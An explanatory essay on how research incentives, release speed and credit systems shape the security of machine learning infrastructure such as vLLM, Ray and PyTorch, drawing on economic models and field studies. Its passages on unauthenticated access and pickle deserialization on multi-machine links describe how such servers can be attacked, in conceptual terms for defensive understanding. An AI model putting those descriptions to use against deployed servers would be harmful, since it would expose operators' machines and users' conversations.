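# How research culture, release speed and incentives affect the security of machine learning software

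## How research code becomes machine learning infrastructure

Machine learning software is the code that trains AI models, stores them and runs them for users. Much of it began as research code, written to produce or accompany a paper, an experiment or a competition entry. Some of that code has since become infrastructure that organisations depend on to run live services. For example, vLLM is an inference server, a program that loads a trained model and answers requests to it over a network. A graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, started it as a side project in 2022, and Amazon and LinkedIn have since built products on it.

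The security of machine learning software depends mostly on ordinary programming decisions, such as which files a program loads, which network connections it accepts and whether it checks a password. Adversarial machine learning is a separate subject that deals with attacks on a model's behaviour or training data. Somebody who breaks into an inference server can read users' conversations or take over the machine without having to fool the model.

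Much machine learning software reached production without the security work that is usual for other software, and there are several possible reasons. Universities reward papers more than maintenance. Users and investors reward whoever releases first. Developers may know little about security, or may never have expected anyone to run a business on their code. The best remedy depends on which reason matters most. For example, security training will not help much if developers already know what to do but nobody rewards them for doing it.

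### From prototype to live service

A researcher writes a prototype to get results for a paper, then puts the code in a public repository, usually on the hosting site GitHub, so that others can check or extend the work. Outsiders download it and ask for features. Some make it a dependency, which means that their own program installs it and calls it automatically. Finally, an organisation offers customers a program that contains the code. Each person decides only that the code is good enough for their own purpose, so it can reach production without anyone deciding that it is ready.

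Most research code never becomes infrastructure. Zhang (2019), in *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers*, found that 44% of 1,798 repositories had fewer than ten commits (recorded changes to the code), and only 20% had received a commit in the 90 days before the count in January 2019. Wattanakriengkrai, Chinthanet and colleagues (2020), in *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers*, studied 20,278 more active repositories from 2014 to 2018, which had at least 100 commits in their two busiest years and appeared to cite a paper on their front page. Machine learning was the most common topic, and the owners tended to be academics. An average over all research repositories therefore mostly describes code that is no longer used, while the security risk is in the few projects with many users.

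vLLM is one of those few, and its history is well documented. In the autumn of 2022, as Kwon, in *PagedAttention & vLLM for Efficient LLM Inference*, dates it, his lab at Berkeley was running a demonstration of OPT-175B, a large language model that Meta had released. The demo worked but was very slow. In an interview for The a16z Show's *Inferact* (2026), Woosuk Kwon recalled that he started a small side project to speed it up and thought it might take a couple of weeks.

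Memory limits how many requests a language model server can handle at once. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). Existing servers set aside one unbroken stretch of memory per request, long enough for the longest possible answer. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of this memory held anything useful. Their method splits the memory into small blocks that can sit anywhere, much as an operating system manages memory in pages, and a request takes a new block only when its answer grows. Reducing the waste let the server handle more requests at once, which raised throughput two to four times with no extra delay.

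vLLM was in live use before its paper was published. From mid-April 2023 it ran behind Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors chat with different models, and handled an average of 30,000 requests a day, according to *vLLM*, the launch post by Kwon, Li and colleagues. The website's own serving program, FastChat, already depended on it as a back end. The public release followed on 20 June 2023, when wskwon (2023), evidently Kwon, posted it on the forum Hacker News. One command installed the software and another started a server that accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service. The paper followed in September, a month before its presentation at a conference on operating systems. It describes about 10,500 lines of code, which the researchers tested for throughput, delay and memory use, but the main text does not discuss attackers.

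vLLM then grew quickly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave it a grant in August 2023. The number of contributors rose from 190 to 740 during 2024, according to the team's review of the year (vLLM, 2025), which also lists Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and LinkedIn's AI features as users. On 7 May 2025, vLLM joined the PyTorch Foundation, a vendor-neutral body that hosts open-source AI projects (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). In the a16z interview, Simon Mo, another of the project's leaders, said vLLM was running on 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs around the clock. This is a founder's estimate given to an investor, but its order of magnitude fits the list of users.

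Ray, a system for spreading computation over many machines, also began as research code. Three Berkeley researchers built it to scale up their own reinforcement learning experiments, and companies now use it to process data and to train and serve models.

### The security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's operator did not mean to allow. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually receive a public identifier called a CVE. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), for instance, describes a flaw in vLLM that let people use a server without the key, in effect a password, that its operator had set. Outside auditors found the flaw while reading source code. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists it as critical, with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

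Remote code execution is worse than a bypassed password check. It lets an attacker run their own commands on another machine over a network, and so access whatever the program on that machine can reach, including the model, users' messages and often neighbouring machines.

Deserialization is a common way for attackers to run their own code in machine learning software. A running program holds its data as objects in memory. It converts them to bytes to save or send them, and deserialization converts the bytes back into objects. Python, the language of most machine learning code, has a built-in format for this called pickle. Researchers like it because one line of code will save almost anything. This is possible because a pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which may include calls to functions. Whoever wrote the bytes can therefore choose what runs when somebody loads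 them. This is how pickle normally works, and it is harmless as long as the bytes come from a trusted source.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a case where that condition could fail. vLLM can split a model that is too big for one machine across several. In the older version of its engine, the secondary machines connected to a primary one and unpickled any messages they received. An attacker who had taken over the primary machine, or who could redirect traffic on the same network, could send a crafted pickle and run commands on the secondary machines. The developers decided not to fix this because they had already switched the old engine off by default, the fix was "fairly invasive", and they expected few people to use that set-up. They advised users to keep the machines on a secure network. A closely related flaw spread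 between inference servers as developers copied code from one another.

Static analysis tools inspect source code for likely flaws without running it. In seconds, they can list every place where a program loads a pickle. They are much worse at determining whether a stranger could supply the pickle, so the number of warnings is only a rough measure of danger.

A security policy is a project's published instructions for reporting vulnerabilities privately, which gives the maintainers (the people with authority to accept changes and publish releases) time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the problem. Under vLLM's *Security Policy*, people report vulnerabilities through a private form. Remote code execution that needs no special access is rated critical, or high if it occurs in a multi-machine set-up. For both ratings, the developers write the fix in a private copy of the code and coordinate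 with selected organisations before disclosing the vulnerability. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced this advance notice in August 2025, at first only for distributors of open-source operating systems.

### What changes on the way, and what stays

The most obvious change when research code becomes infrastructure is who uses it. In 2022 the users were people trying out a lab's demo, and by 2025 they were shoppers on Amazon. Serving them involves data that someone might want to steal and hardware worth hijacking. The network changes too. Inside a research cluster, everyone who can reach a machine is more or less a colleague, so a program that trusts every incoming message causes no trouble. A company may run the same program on rented machines, next to systems it does not control.

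Defaults change far less. vLLM's developers added their first security guide, *Security Guide* (2025), on 28 April 2025, 22 months after the software's public release. It warned that all communication between machines in a multi-machine deployment is "insecure by default" and belongs on an isolated network. The current guide, vLLM's *Security*, has the same sentence, along with a long list of functions that the API key does not protect. One of them gives anyone who can reach the server the same access to the model that the key is supposed to control, and the developers tell operators to put a separate program in front of the server to control access.

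Some of these defaults came from further upstream. vLLM relies on PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write their models, for part of the traffic between machines. PyTorch's developers left authorization out of that component "for performance reasons" and intended it only for internal networks. OSV records a case in which vLLM's developers meant an interface to be reachable only at a private address, but PyTorch opened it on every network connection the machine had, which led to remote code execution. Ray is built on a comparable assumption, so anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run any code on it.

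An operator who reads the guide and isolates the machines can run vLLM safely enough, so the PyTorch Foundation had some basis for advertising the project's "enterprise-grade security". But many operators will keep the default settings. In his doctoral thesis, *Building Open Source Inference Serving Systems*, Mo (2026) concluded from three years of work on Ray's serving component that users rarely tune parameters. He was arguing for defaults that perform well, but the point applies at least as strongly to safe defaults.

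The account of hardening vLLM for production in Mo's thesis covers memory leaks, timing bugs, drops in speed and wrong results on particular chips. Paying users notice and report these failures, whereas an open port causes no visible trouble until someone finds it. Mo also writes that enterprise requirements for Ray's serving component, including security, often conflicted with the aim of keeping things simple.

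The goal and the people in charge also stayed much the same. Kwon and Li (2023), in *First Meetup @ SF*, introduced themselves as doctoral students and set out to build the fastest and easiest-to-use engine of its kind. Fifteen months later, the team repeated that goal almost word for word in its review of 2024. Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Inferact Launched*, announced a company to develop vLLM further. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had $150 million in funding. Its founding members included the two professors who had supervised Mo's thesis and co-written the original paper. Newcomers also joined the project. An early version of vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* lists two people who handle vulnerability reports, Mo and Russell Bryant of the software company Red Hat, and the current version lists four.

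### Four explanations

Universities hire and promote researchers based on academic credit, meaning their publications, citations and reputation. If academic credit is the main cause of weak security in research code, researchers could do the security work but skip it because it brings them no credit. The same researchers should then do more of it once an employer pays for it or a conference requires it. Academic projects should also be less secure than commercial ones that release equally fast and have equally skilled developers.

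If the rewards for speed are to blame for security flaws, companies competing for users should ship the same flaws as graduate students, and the flaws should be concentrated in features that developers added in a hurry. The strongest evidence would be a company that has capable security engineers and no papers to write but still postpones security work until it has won its market.

If a lack of expertise were the cause, developers with plenty of time and every reason to be careful would still load a pickle from the network because they do not know what it can do. Training, or a clear warning at the right moment, should then make a large difference. Experiments are the best test of this explanation because the experimenter can give all participants the same time and pay. Developers who accurately document a danger but leave it in place would be evidence against it. vLLM's developers did that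 with the old engine, although by then the team included people with security experience, and the original developers may have known less.

The remaining possibility is that the code was safe in the setting it was written for and became dangerous when other people used it elsewhere. If so, most of the flaws should be in the networking code, and they should have been harmless in the lab. Code that the same developers wrote later, knowing that companies depended on it, should have few of them. PyTorch's unprotected traffic fits this explanation well. vLLM is a weaker fit because it was serving the public before it had a paper, and contributors introduced its password flaw (in version 0.3.0) and its pickle flaw (in 0.5.2) after the first public release, when the project already had outside users.

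One project is not enough to separate the four causes, partly because they influence each other. A lab that gets no credit for security has little reason to recruit anyone who knows about it. The Red Hat engineers who joined vLLM had expertise and an employer that paid them to use it, so either expertise or incentives could explain the improvements that followed. To separate the causes, a study has to find or create a situation in which one changes while the other three stay roughly the same.

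## What economic theory predicts about early release

Economists choose a model's assumptions, so they can change one cause and hold the others fixed. The usual models of software release assume a maker who knows that the product has bugs (flaws of any kind, including vulnerabilities) and has the skill to fix them. If early release still benefits such a maker, insecure software can arise without ignorance. Other kinds of evidence are needed to show whether real developers face those incentives.

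### Incentives as a cause of insecurity

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity comes at least as much from perverse incentives as from technical failure. His first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails.

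Economists call a cost that falls on someone else an externality. Anderson illustrates this with an example from the economist Hal Varian about attacks in early 2000, when attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. A computer's owner might pay $100 for software that protects the machine, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers using it against Amazon. Likewise, a developer who leaves a security flaw in a free inference server loses little when someone breaks into a user's copy of it.

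Externalities explain why a maker might neglect security. Anderson used the economics of networks to explain why the maker would also hurry. Many information products become more valuable to each user as more people use them. They are expensive to develop and almost free to copy, so price competition alone would drive revenue towards zero. Switching to another product later is costly, which keeps existing customers from leaving (economists call this lock-in). Together these features tend to produce one dominant firm, and they make early entry very valuable. Anderson wrote that under these conditions the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational.

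A new platform also has to attract developers to write programs for it, and compulsory security controls make their work harder. Anderson gave this as the reason Microsoft shipped Windows 95 with little or no security support. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalled that this idea seemed to catch the attention of his first audience because it did not depend on Microsoft's engineers being careless. vLLM's developers likewise made their server easy to install and start, and a compulsory password would have added a step.

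Buyers usually cannot tell which products are secure, so they cannot correct this by preferring them. Anderson explained the effect with George Akerlof's model of the used car market. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Someone choosing an inference server can measure its speed in an afternoon, but an expert needs much longer to judge its security, so developers have good reason to compete on speed.

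Anderson picked his cases to illustrate his argument, and the four banking systems surely differed in more than their rules on disputed withdrawals. He showed that incentives can lead competent people to produce insecure systems, but he did not measure how much insecurity incentives cause.

### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) formally models how a firm chooses when to release a software product and how much to invest in patches, which are corrections sent to people who already have the software. An earlier release leaves more bugs in the product. Sales depend on both the release date and the level of patching. The central assumption is that a patch has a fixed cost, so a firm pays about the same to write one whether it has a hundred users or a million.

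An example with invented figures shows how the number of customers affects a firm's decision to release early. Suppose that fixing a flaw before release would take a month, and that the delay would lose the firm $20 of profit per customer. Releasing now and patching the flaw later would cost an extra $50,000. With 1,000 customers, the delay would cost only $20,000, so the firm waits. With 100,000 customers, the delay would cost $2 million, so the firm releases at once. Early release is more profitable when dN > F, where d is the profit lost per customer by waiting, N is the number of customers and F is the fixed cost of the patch.

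Unlike a software firm, a carmaker has to have each car repaired separately. If a repair costs $50 and a delay costs $20 per car, the carmaker should wait whether it sells a thousand cars or a hundred thousand. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a larger market encourages a software firm to release a buggier product earlier, but market size does not affect the quality of physical goods.

A less expected result of the model is that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably mainly because a monopolist serves too small a market. The chapter *Economics* (2020) in Anderson's security textbook illustrates this with flats in a university town. Competing landlords would let all 1,000 flats at $1,000 a month, but a single landlord earns more by letting 800 at $1,400 and leaving the rest empty. A software monopolist that sells to fewer people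 has fewer customers to spread the cost of a patch over, so it has less reason to release early and repair later. Meanwhile, people who would have been happy to use an imperfect program go without one.

A maker can therefore release software with bugs without cheating anyone. Early access has real value, as it did for vLLM's first users. But the result depends on sales responding to quality. If buyers notice crashes but cannot see vulnerabilities, a firm can be too cautious about crashes and too careless about security in the same product.

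Competition makes firms release sooner. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second firm and found that the one whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patching. Patching and early entry reinforce each other, since a firm that can patch quickly can release with more bugs. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined flaws that several vendors shared and found that competition also affects how long vendors take to patch.

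Early release has a further attraction, which is that users do some of the testing. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, modelled the discovery of bugs with the equation

dD/dt = r(t) × (B − D(t)).

Here B is the number of bugs at the start, D(t) is the number found by time t, and r(t) is the rate of discovery per remaining bug. Before release, r is the firm's own testing effort. The model assumes that the firm stops testing after release, when r becomes the number of users, times the share who send error reports, times each user's contribution. Users of a popular product can soon provide more testing effort than the firm's own testers ever did. But the firm loses goodwill at a rate proportional to the number of bugs multiplied by the number of users. Because of this loss, better error reporting can sometimes make a later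 release worthwhile.

The equation fits crashes much better than vulnerabilities, because a program that crashes can send a report automatically. Users seldom notice an open port, and outsiders who find it have no reason to tell the developer.

### When the maker runs the software

*Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) models a vendor that runs its software as an online service and one that sells copies for customers to install. In the model, the online vendor does best by releasing earlier and with more defects than the other vendor, and by patching a smaller proportion of them. It also earns a larger profit, despite its higher defect costs. This result is contrary to Anderson's rule, which suggests that the online vendor would be more careful because it bears more of the cost of defects.

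Choudhary and Zhang found that online software may have fewer defects left after patching than is socially efficient, even though it has more than installed software, so the online vendor does not necessarily release too early for society's good. Their result is about defects in general, and one that exposes customers' conversations may not behave like the average. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that a company that runs its own inference servers will wait longer to release than a lab that gives the code away. Shifting costs to the maker increases care only if the change does not also make early release more profitable.

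### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A maker can release an inference server now or delay it for security work. The delay would cost the maker $100,000 in lost sales and cut the chance of a $5 million breach from 10% to 2%. The expected loss from a breach would fall from $500,000 to $100,000, a saving of $400,000. If the maker bore the whole loss, the delay would be worth $300,000 more than it cost.

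If the maker bears only 10% of the loss, and customers and the people whose data those customers hold bear the rest, the delay saves the maker $40,000 but still costs it $100,000, so the maker releases at once. Immediate release is better for the maker whenever its share of the loss is below the break-even point of 25%, which is the cost of the delay divided by the total expected saving ($100,000 / $400,000).

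Other causes can lead to the same decision. A maker who bears the whole loss but thinks breaches are ten times rarer than they are will also expect the delay to save only $40,000, and will also release. This is the expertise explanation, and an outside observer can't distinguish it from the incentive explanation. The code may also be meant to run only in a laboratory, where a break-in would do $50,000 of damage. The delay then saves just $4,000, and releasing is the right choice. That changes if a company installs the same code, because the possible damage rises to $5 million.

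A race to market can lead even a maker who bears all the losses to release too early. If a month's delay would save $400,000 but let a rival capture the market, it might cost the maker $500,000. The maker counts that full amount when deciding, although most of it is not a loss to society because the customers buy from the rival instead.

One remedy is to make vendors pay for more of the damage, which in this example means more than 25%, but *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* concludes that this is often inefficient. A liable vendor may invest more in security, but it tends to limit its liability by raising prices so that fewer people use its software. The paper favours security standards where there is little risk of attack before a patch exists, and sharing the cost of patching where that risk is higher. Developers of free software can't limit their liability by raising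 prices, so many would probably withdraw their code if they became liable for breaches.

### Racing to publish

An academic group that delays release mainly risks another group publishing first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a month of security work raises this risk by five percentage points and that being first is worth $50,000 to a student's career. The month then costs the student an expected $2,500. If the student bears none of the loss from a breach, the delay saves the student nothing, so even this small cost favors early release.

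However, the student would do the security work if it brought a personal benefit of more than $2,500, so the break-even share is only about 0.6% of the $400,000 saving. If academic rewards are the main problem, a modest requirement from a conference or funder might be enough to change behaviour. A company that stands to lose its market would need a much stronger incentive. This conclusion depends on the invented numbers, and a paper that decides whether someone gets a permanent job is worth far more than $50,000.

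*Economics* models start-ups racing for a market as an auction in which every bidder pays and only one wins. Research groups racing to publish first are in much the same position, since the group that comes second has already done the research. Each group therefore has reason to cut any work that does not help it finish first. A firm can recover the cost of getting its product right by version 3 through later sales, but a research group receives most of its academic credit when the paper appears, so it has less reason to produce a version 3.

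A group can publish a paper and hold the code back, so publication pressure does not explain every early release of research code. vLLM's developers released their code before their paper. They may have wanted to establish priority, but a race for users explains that order at least as well.

Delaying research also harms society. *Economics* treats published research as the standard example of work whose producer is not fully paid for its benefit to others, and reports an estimate that the world does only a quarter of the research it ideally should. A rule that held back all research code until it was safe for production would worsen this shortage, even though most of the repositories it delayed would never be deployed.

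### Where the assumptions fail

Releasing software early and fixing it later works only if the fixes reach the users. Vendors that host their software online can install a fix themselves, but people who run their own copies have to learn of the patch and apply it. Free software makes this harder because the developers often do not know who their users are. Someone who has copied a few hundred lines into another project will not receive the patch even if they update everything. Often no patch exists because the developers have stopped working on the code.

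The fixed cost of a patch can also be higher than it looks at release. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) reproduces estimates that fixing a problem later in a system's life costs five to seven times as much as fixing it at the start, and that fixing it later still costs at least ten times as much. It adds that security lacks the measurements needed for comparable estimates. vLLM's developers left the pickle flaw in its old engine unfixed partly because the repair was so invasive, which fits this pattern.

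The earlier formula assumes that little happens between release and repair, and this is its most troublesome assumption for security. A patch can stop crashes, but it cannot recover stolen data. The total harm grows with the number of users, so the formula changes. If each user suffers an average harm h before the patch arrives and the maker bears a share s of it, early release is profitable when (d − sh)N > F. A large market then favours early release only if d, the maker's loss per user from waiting, exceeds sh, the harm it bears per user. If s is close to zero, the harm has almost no effect on the maker's decision. The average harm h may also rise with N, because a widely used product is a better target. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) made this effect central to their model of software security.

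Attackers also need far less effort than defenders. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds far more, but probably misses the one the attacker found. Anderson put the defender's total at 100,000 bugs and the chance that they include the attacker's bug at 10%. His assumptions give 10,000 bugs and 1%, which makes his point stronger. However, according to Anderson's 2012 history, his student Andy Ozment studied real bug reports and concluded that software becomes more secure with age. So patching helps, but a product's early users take the greatest risk.

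The models also assume that makers seek profit, which is often false for volunteers and students. They lose no revenue by delaying, so the formula for early release applies only if users, reputation or priority take the place of money. Patching brings them no revenue either. A company with a million customers can easily pay for a $50,000 patch, but a student with as many users would have to do the same work unpaid, and may have graduated. The fixed cost that encourages a large company to repair its software later can therefore lead a volunteer to leave it unrepaired.

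Developers can still maintain software that earns them no profit. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) found that open source vendors released patches faster than closed source ones. It also found that publishing a vulnerability made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Those vendors were probably better organised than a typical research group, so the finding applies better to vLLM today than to a repository whose only developer has left.

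Most of Anderson's argument still applies when the price is zero. Free projects compete for users and contributors, developers choose whichever is easiest to install, and few can judge its security. Lock-in is weaker for inference servers that copy OpenAI's request format, because an operator can easily replace one with another. The developers of a leading project therefore have less protection from rivals than Microsoft had, so they have less time to stop adding features and improve security in a later version.

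## Field studies of academic credit for software

The economic models show how a race for academic credit could lead researchers to neglect security, but not whether it does. James Howison and James Herbsleb, who study how people organise software work, investigated this by tracing scientific software back to the people who wrote it.

*Scientific Software Production* (2011) took a typical paper from each of three fields (high energy physics, structural biology and microbiology) and investigated how people had produced the software behind it. Sutherland, Neang and Lee summarise the relationships to software that the study found in *Making Software Work Sustainable for the Academic Research Group* (2025). Some researchers wrote code incidentally, on the way to a scientific result, while others wrote it for academic credit or as a service to other scientists. The rewards often did not match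 the work. A physicist who writes software, for example, gains little reputation unless the software makes new physics possible. Three papers are too few to show how common each arrangement is, but they show that people who write "research code" have quite different reasons for maintaining it.

### The BLAST study

In the second study, *Incentives and Integration In Scientific Software Production* (2013), Howison and Herbsleb followed a single program, BLAST, which biologists use to look up DNA and protein sequences in databases of known ones. The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), a US government institute, maintains BLAST, and by 2003 the paper that introduced it was the third most cited of all time. Outsiders had repeatedly copied and improved the code. Howison and Herbsleb interviewed eight people about seven versions, two of them NCBI's own, and found others through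 papers and web searches. They asked why people had developed each improvement, why they had released it, and whether NCBI had merged it into the official version, a step the researchers call integration.

| Improvement | Developer | Main motive | Did NCBI merge the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital/Compaq version | Computer maker | Selling hardware | Yes |
| Apple/Genentech version | Computer maker and a life sciences company | Selling hardware | Yes |
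| Mac OS X port | Biology PhD, during his train commute | Enjoyment | Yes |
| WU-BLAST | Biologist at Washington University | Academic credit | No |
| GPU-BLAST | Two academics working on optimisation | Academic credit | No |
| CUDA-BLAST, FSA-BLAST, CS-BLAST | Authors of academic papers | Academic credit (inferred) | No |

Academic credit strongly motivated people to write improvements and publish the code. But NCBI merged none of the five improvements that people made for credit, while it merged all three of the others. Digital wanted its code in the official version so that its staff could stop updating a separate one, and because customers trusted "real BLAST" more. The academics would also have liked to stop maintaining their own code, but they worried about who would get the credit once it was merged.

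Howison and Herbsleb explain this by comparing reputation with money. Companies that sell a joint product can split the proceeds, but researchers can't split a reputation, because it depends on what other people later choose to cite. BLAST's users cite the original paper, whose list of authors is fixed, so someone whose code is merged into BLAST may gain no citations even if every biologist runs it. One interviewee feared that "improvements would be consumed". The best solution for someone who improved BLAST was a new joint paper for everyone to cite, but the original authors would then lose citations to the old one. NCBI's staff also entered merged code under their own usernames, so the code's history did not show who had written it.

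Open-source volunteers also work for reputation, but they integrate their changes readily. According to Howison and Herbsleb, they differ from academics because their projects record who wrote each change and their reputation comes directly from software, so even a ten-line patch earns credit. An academic needs enough new material for a paper, which encourages large changes that are harder to merge.

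Other explanations fit the cases less well. NCBI probably didn't turn down WU-BLAST's improvements because too few users needed them, since they included searches that allow gaps in a sequence, which were useful to almost everyone. NCBI later added this feature with its own code. The work of merging is also a weaker explanation. Merging should have become easier after NCBI rewrote BLAST in separate modules, but GPU-BLAST's developers built on the rewritten code and still released a separate version. In a talk, *Academic reputation and scientific software development*, Howison said the redesign had surprisingly little effect on how people contributed.

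The pattern rests on very few cases. For three of the five unmerged improvements, Howison and Herbsleb inferred the motive from the fact that the developers had published papers. All three merged improvements had some support from a computer maker. Apple gave the volunteers who ported software free computers and invited NCBI's staff to its headquarters, which may have eased integration whatever the developer's motive. WU-BLAST's author later sold commercial licences, so money may have helped to keep his code separate. Scientific projects at the time also rarely had public repositories showing authorship. Today a merged change on GitHub usually keeps its author's name, which weakens part of the mechanism, though citations still go to the paper. *On credit attribution and research software* (2026), about a dispute in theoretical physics, describes the same problem with citations, where later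 work builds on the citation record of whichever paper has become the standard reference.

### What the mechanism implies for security

Howison and Herbsleb did not measure security, so applying their account to it is an inference. A typical security fix changes a few lines in a program that someone else is known for, which is too little for a paper. Researchers who hesitate to merge a faster search because they fear losing credit have even less reason to spend a week on a fix that could not earn them any.

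Separate copies add to the problem because fixes to the official version do not reach them. The BLAST copies tended to be short-lived, and their developers seem to have stopped updating the websites without announcing that the projects were over.

Commercial motives may be a better incentive than academic credit for fixing security flaws. A company that depends on an inference server needs the fixes itself, and contributing them to the main project saves it from having to reapply them to every new release. Digital reasoned this way about BLAST, and the same logic may apply to Red Hat's work on vLLM. Academic credit can still encourage some security work, because a researcher who discovers an interesting vulnerability can publish a paper about it, but it probably rewards finding flaws much more than fixing them.

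### Credit for code in machine learning

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) provides the closest parallel in machine learning. It checked whether the methods in 1,598 papers, all proposing general ways to train language models by reinforcement learning, had reached any of seven open-source frameworks used for such training. Only 37 papers' methods had. Of the rest, maintainers had publicly declined or redirected proposals for 12, and about 95% had left no trace in the frameworks' public discussions. Papers whose methods were adopted were no more likely to have released code than the others, at 44% in both groups. For the methods that three or more frameworks adopted, the papers' own authors made only 6 of the 70 additions.

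Machine learning researchers therefore also develop and release code much more often than they integrate it. Hidden credit is a less convincing reason here, because a method usually keeps its name inside a framework, and one framework, TRL, asks contributors to add the paper to an index, so integration ought to advertise the paper. A simpler explanation is that researchers have most of their credit once the paper is out, while writing tests and answering reviewers takes time. Many of the methods may also not deserve inclusion, and contributors can't count on a reply, since half of the 28 unmerged code proposals Pan found got none from anyone except the proposer. Pan did not study the authors' motives.

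In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) linked 138,596 papers to their code repositories and compared researchers by h-index, a common measure of academic standing. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. After adjusting for the number of papers, people who contributed code to all their papers had h-indices about 62% lower than people who never did. More than nine in ten of the papers studied came from Papers with Code, an index mainly of machine learning research.

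Seniority probably accounts for much of this gap. About 70% of first authors contributed code, compared with under 8% of last authors, who are often lab heads with decades of citations. Among people who were usually first authors, the gap for constant coders shrank to about 22%, and occasional coders had h-indices 15% higher than non-coders. So some coding seems compatible with academic success, but specialising in it may be a disadvantage.

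Brown and colleagues also found that 28.6% of the papers in a narrower sample had a code contributor who did not appear to be an author. When they checked 200 of these contributors by hand, about three in ten were authors their matching program had missed, and another three in ten were unclear, so the true share of papers with uncredited coders is probably a good deal lower. The sample also leaves out repositories still active more than 90 days after publication, which excludes projects that went on to become infrastructure.

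### Hiring, promotion and funding

Advice to academic employers has long mentioned alternatives to journal papers. In its 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, objected to judging computer scientists by journal articles alone. American University's tenure criteria for computer scientists list software among the things that "also transmit ideas". On the CRA's behalf, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* that employers treat competitive conference papers as the main form of publication and recognise open-source software among the other outputs.

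The same group's longer *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025) suggests that committees consider downloads and user numbers when they assess software, but leave the final judgement to experts. It warns that somebody can write a widely used program without making a significant intellectual contribution. It classes managing open-source repositories as service, along with organising conferences, and universities generally give service less weight than research. The guidance calls such work important and asks employers to recognise it. Still, a researcher who spent a year making an inference server safe would have a weaker case for promotion than one who spent it making the server twice as fast and published the method.

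Formal policies are further behind. Barker, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Policy Pathways for Supporting Research Software*, collected policies from research institutions around the world and found that few dealt substantively with software when assessing researchers. They also cite a small but more encouraging survey by Science Europe, in which 10 of 16 responding organisations counted open-source software in a researcher's record. Hundreds of institutions have signed a declaration that commits them to valuing software. Barker and colleagues blame the slow progress partly on a lack of good measures. Committees understand citations, but GitHub stars (public bookmarks) are unreliable, and some people buy them.

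Better measures of use would not necessarily help with security. In *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 works on measuring research software and concluded that maintenance, code review and user support mostly go uncounted. They treat credit and security as separate kinds of measures. Someone who fixes a security hole may improve the project's security measures without gaining any citations or downloads. This gap matters more with AI tools, which produce code faster than people can review it. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by half in a year, and the amount of code in each change more than doubled.

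Maintenance is a similar problem for funders. At a 2024 meeting of researchers with software grants from the US National Science Foundation, participants complained that people saw grants for sustaining software as the "end of funding". Their recommendations, in *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting* (2025), include giving software the same weight as papers in grant reports and considering its adoption when deciding on renewals. These changes would give researchers a reason to maintain software after the first paper, which would make users more likely to get patches.

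### Attempts to change the rewards

One approach is to turn software into a citable publication, which academics already count. *Reproducibility and Open Science in Lattice Quantum Field Theory* (2025) describes how the Journal of Open Source Software does this. A developer submits a short description of a repository, reviewers examine the software itself, and the developer receives a permanent identifier that others can cite. *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (2007), by Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, made an earlier case for publishing open-source software.

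Software journals still have a small reach. Brown and colleagues found roughly 3,000 candidate papers in the Journal of Open Source Software and 700 in a similar journal, SoftwareX, compared with about 180,000 in Papers with Code. They found a smaller h-index gap for constant coders who mainly published software articles (33%, against 63% for those who mainly published preprints), but people who choose software journals may differ in other ways. Developers also get credit from a journal article for a particular release, and years of later patches bring them no more unless new users keep citing the article.

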